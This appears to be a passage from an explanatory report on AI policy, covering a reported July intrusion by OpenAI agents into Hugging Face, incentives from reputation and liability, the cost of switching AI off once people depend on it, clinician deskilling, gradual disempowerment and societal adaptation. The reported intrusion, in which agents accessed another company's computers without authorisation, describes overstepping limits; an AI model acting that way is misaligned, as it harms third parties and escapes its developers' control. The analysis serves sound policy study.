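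A well-known company also has a reputation to lose. Shah (2026) reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly demanded that OpenAI share its full records with independent researchers and asked for $100 million of computing power to strengthen defences (*OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a technical report the next month. An unknown developer would have faced less pressure to publish one.

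Customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI, though. ChatGPT kept gaining users after the intrusion. This is understandable, because the agents harmed another company and ChatGPT still worked as before. Reputation gives a company a stronger reason to prevent failures that its customers experience than failures during training that harm others.

Liability could strengthen that second reason. Hawley described the principle at the September hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". A legal group sued OpenAI over the intrusion that week, but it sought an order barring unauthorised access to other people's computers, not damages. If courts or legislators made developers pay for such harm, careless testing would cost them money even when no customer noticed.

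### When it becomes too costly to stop

The longer people rely on AI, the harder it is to do without it. Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 caseworkers at $80,000 each, and AI lets it manage with 100, saving $72 million a year in salaries. If a serious fault then forces the office to switch the AI off, the remaining staff can handle only a tenth of the claims. If the office hired 300 caseworkers a year, it would need three years to recover.

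For an extra $16 million a year, the office could keep 300 caseworkers and have them regularly process claims by hand, so that they could handle the most urgent claims in an emergency. But in most years nothing would go wrong, and cutting the extra staff would look like an easy way to save money. A private insurer would have even more reason to cut such staff if its rivals already had.

People can also lose skills while they keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI to look for growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain some of the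 fall. Still, it suggests that a hospital that stops using AI may not immediately perform as well as it did before adopting it.

AI companies are also coming to depend on AI, even for their safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it then had to switch off a suspect model, it might also lose part of its defence.

### Gradual disempowerment

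*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that dependence on AI could lead people to lose control of their future even if no AI system ever attacked its operators. People influence economies and governments partly by buying and voting, and partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

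A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could neglect its citizens with less harm to itself, as some oil-rich states have done. Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in one part of society would speed up changes in others. For example, companies that earned more from AI could lobby for rules that favoured it, and those rules would let AI replace more people. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it, since a firm or country that refused would fall behind.

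An economy can come to depend on AI financially even before AI does much of its work. In the first nine months of 2026, five large technology companies issued $218 billion in bonds, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise another $180 billion between them by selling shares. Pension funds and other savers own many such bonds and shares. A government that ordered a long halt to AI development would therefore impose losses on these investors, even if they used little AI themselves.

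The argument that AI reduces people's influence by replacing workers is much stronger for strong AI than for weaker AI. Weaker AI still needs skilled workers, who keep their bargaining power, and very few firms say they have cut jobs because of it. Voters can also still oppose what AI companies want, as they did over data centres. The early period is a better time to decide which powers people should keep, and to write them into law, because people would have less influence once strong AI had replaced most workers.

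### Time to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about what society can do in that time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they argue that restricting the most capable models will become harder as more developers learn to build them, so society also has to reduce the harm that AI of a given capability can do. People can make harmful use harder, stop that use from causing harm, or limit the damage once harm occurs.

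A criminal can use AI to imitate a daughter's voice and ask her father for money. A voice-cloning company can refuse customers who cannot show that the voice is theirs. If the criminal uses another tool, the father's bank can hold a large transfer to a new account for a day while it checks. If the money goes through anyway, the bank can refund him. These measures do not require governments to keep voice cloning secret, but banks need time to build the checks and the public needs time to learn about the fraud.

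Slow uptake of AI gives firms some of this time. A hospital that introduces AI ward by ward can find out which tasks its staff must still be able to do by hand. But criminals and hostile states can use a new model as soon as they get access to it, so slow uptake protects society mainly from the mistakes of firms that adopt AI, not from attackers.

Defenders can also be slow when the repair is simple. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data for many websites. Someone had corrected the error in Brotli's source code in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, so the correction went unreleased for months and ordinary users still had the flaw. AI helped the defenders here, and Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the problem.

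### When the early period helps more than it harms

Accidents with weaker AI make strong AI safer if people can recover from them, learn what happened, and require every leading developer to fix the cause. The July intrusion was recoverable, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had noticed it. But OpenAI chose most of its own remedies, and no American law yet makes the other developers adopt them. If a rule applied to all of them, a company that stopped to repair a fault would also lose less to its rivals.

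Profits improve safety if the safety work they fund reduces risk by more than the faster progress increases it. This is most likely while developers are finding failures they know how to test for, since money can buy more tests. Later, when researchers may need years to understand a failure, more money cannot fully make up for the lost time. Governments could then do more good by agreeing on limits to the pace of development than by hoping that companies will spend their profits well.

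Dependence on AI does the least harm if people can still stop using it. A hospital could practise working without AI for one day each year, as it already practises for fires and power cuts. If staff got through the day safely, the hospital could give AI more of the work. Otherwise, it would have discovered its dependence while it could still switch the AI back on.
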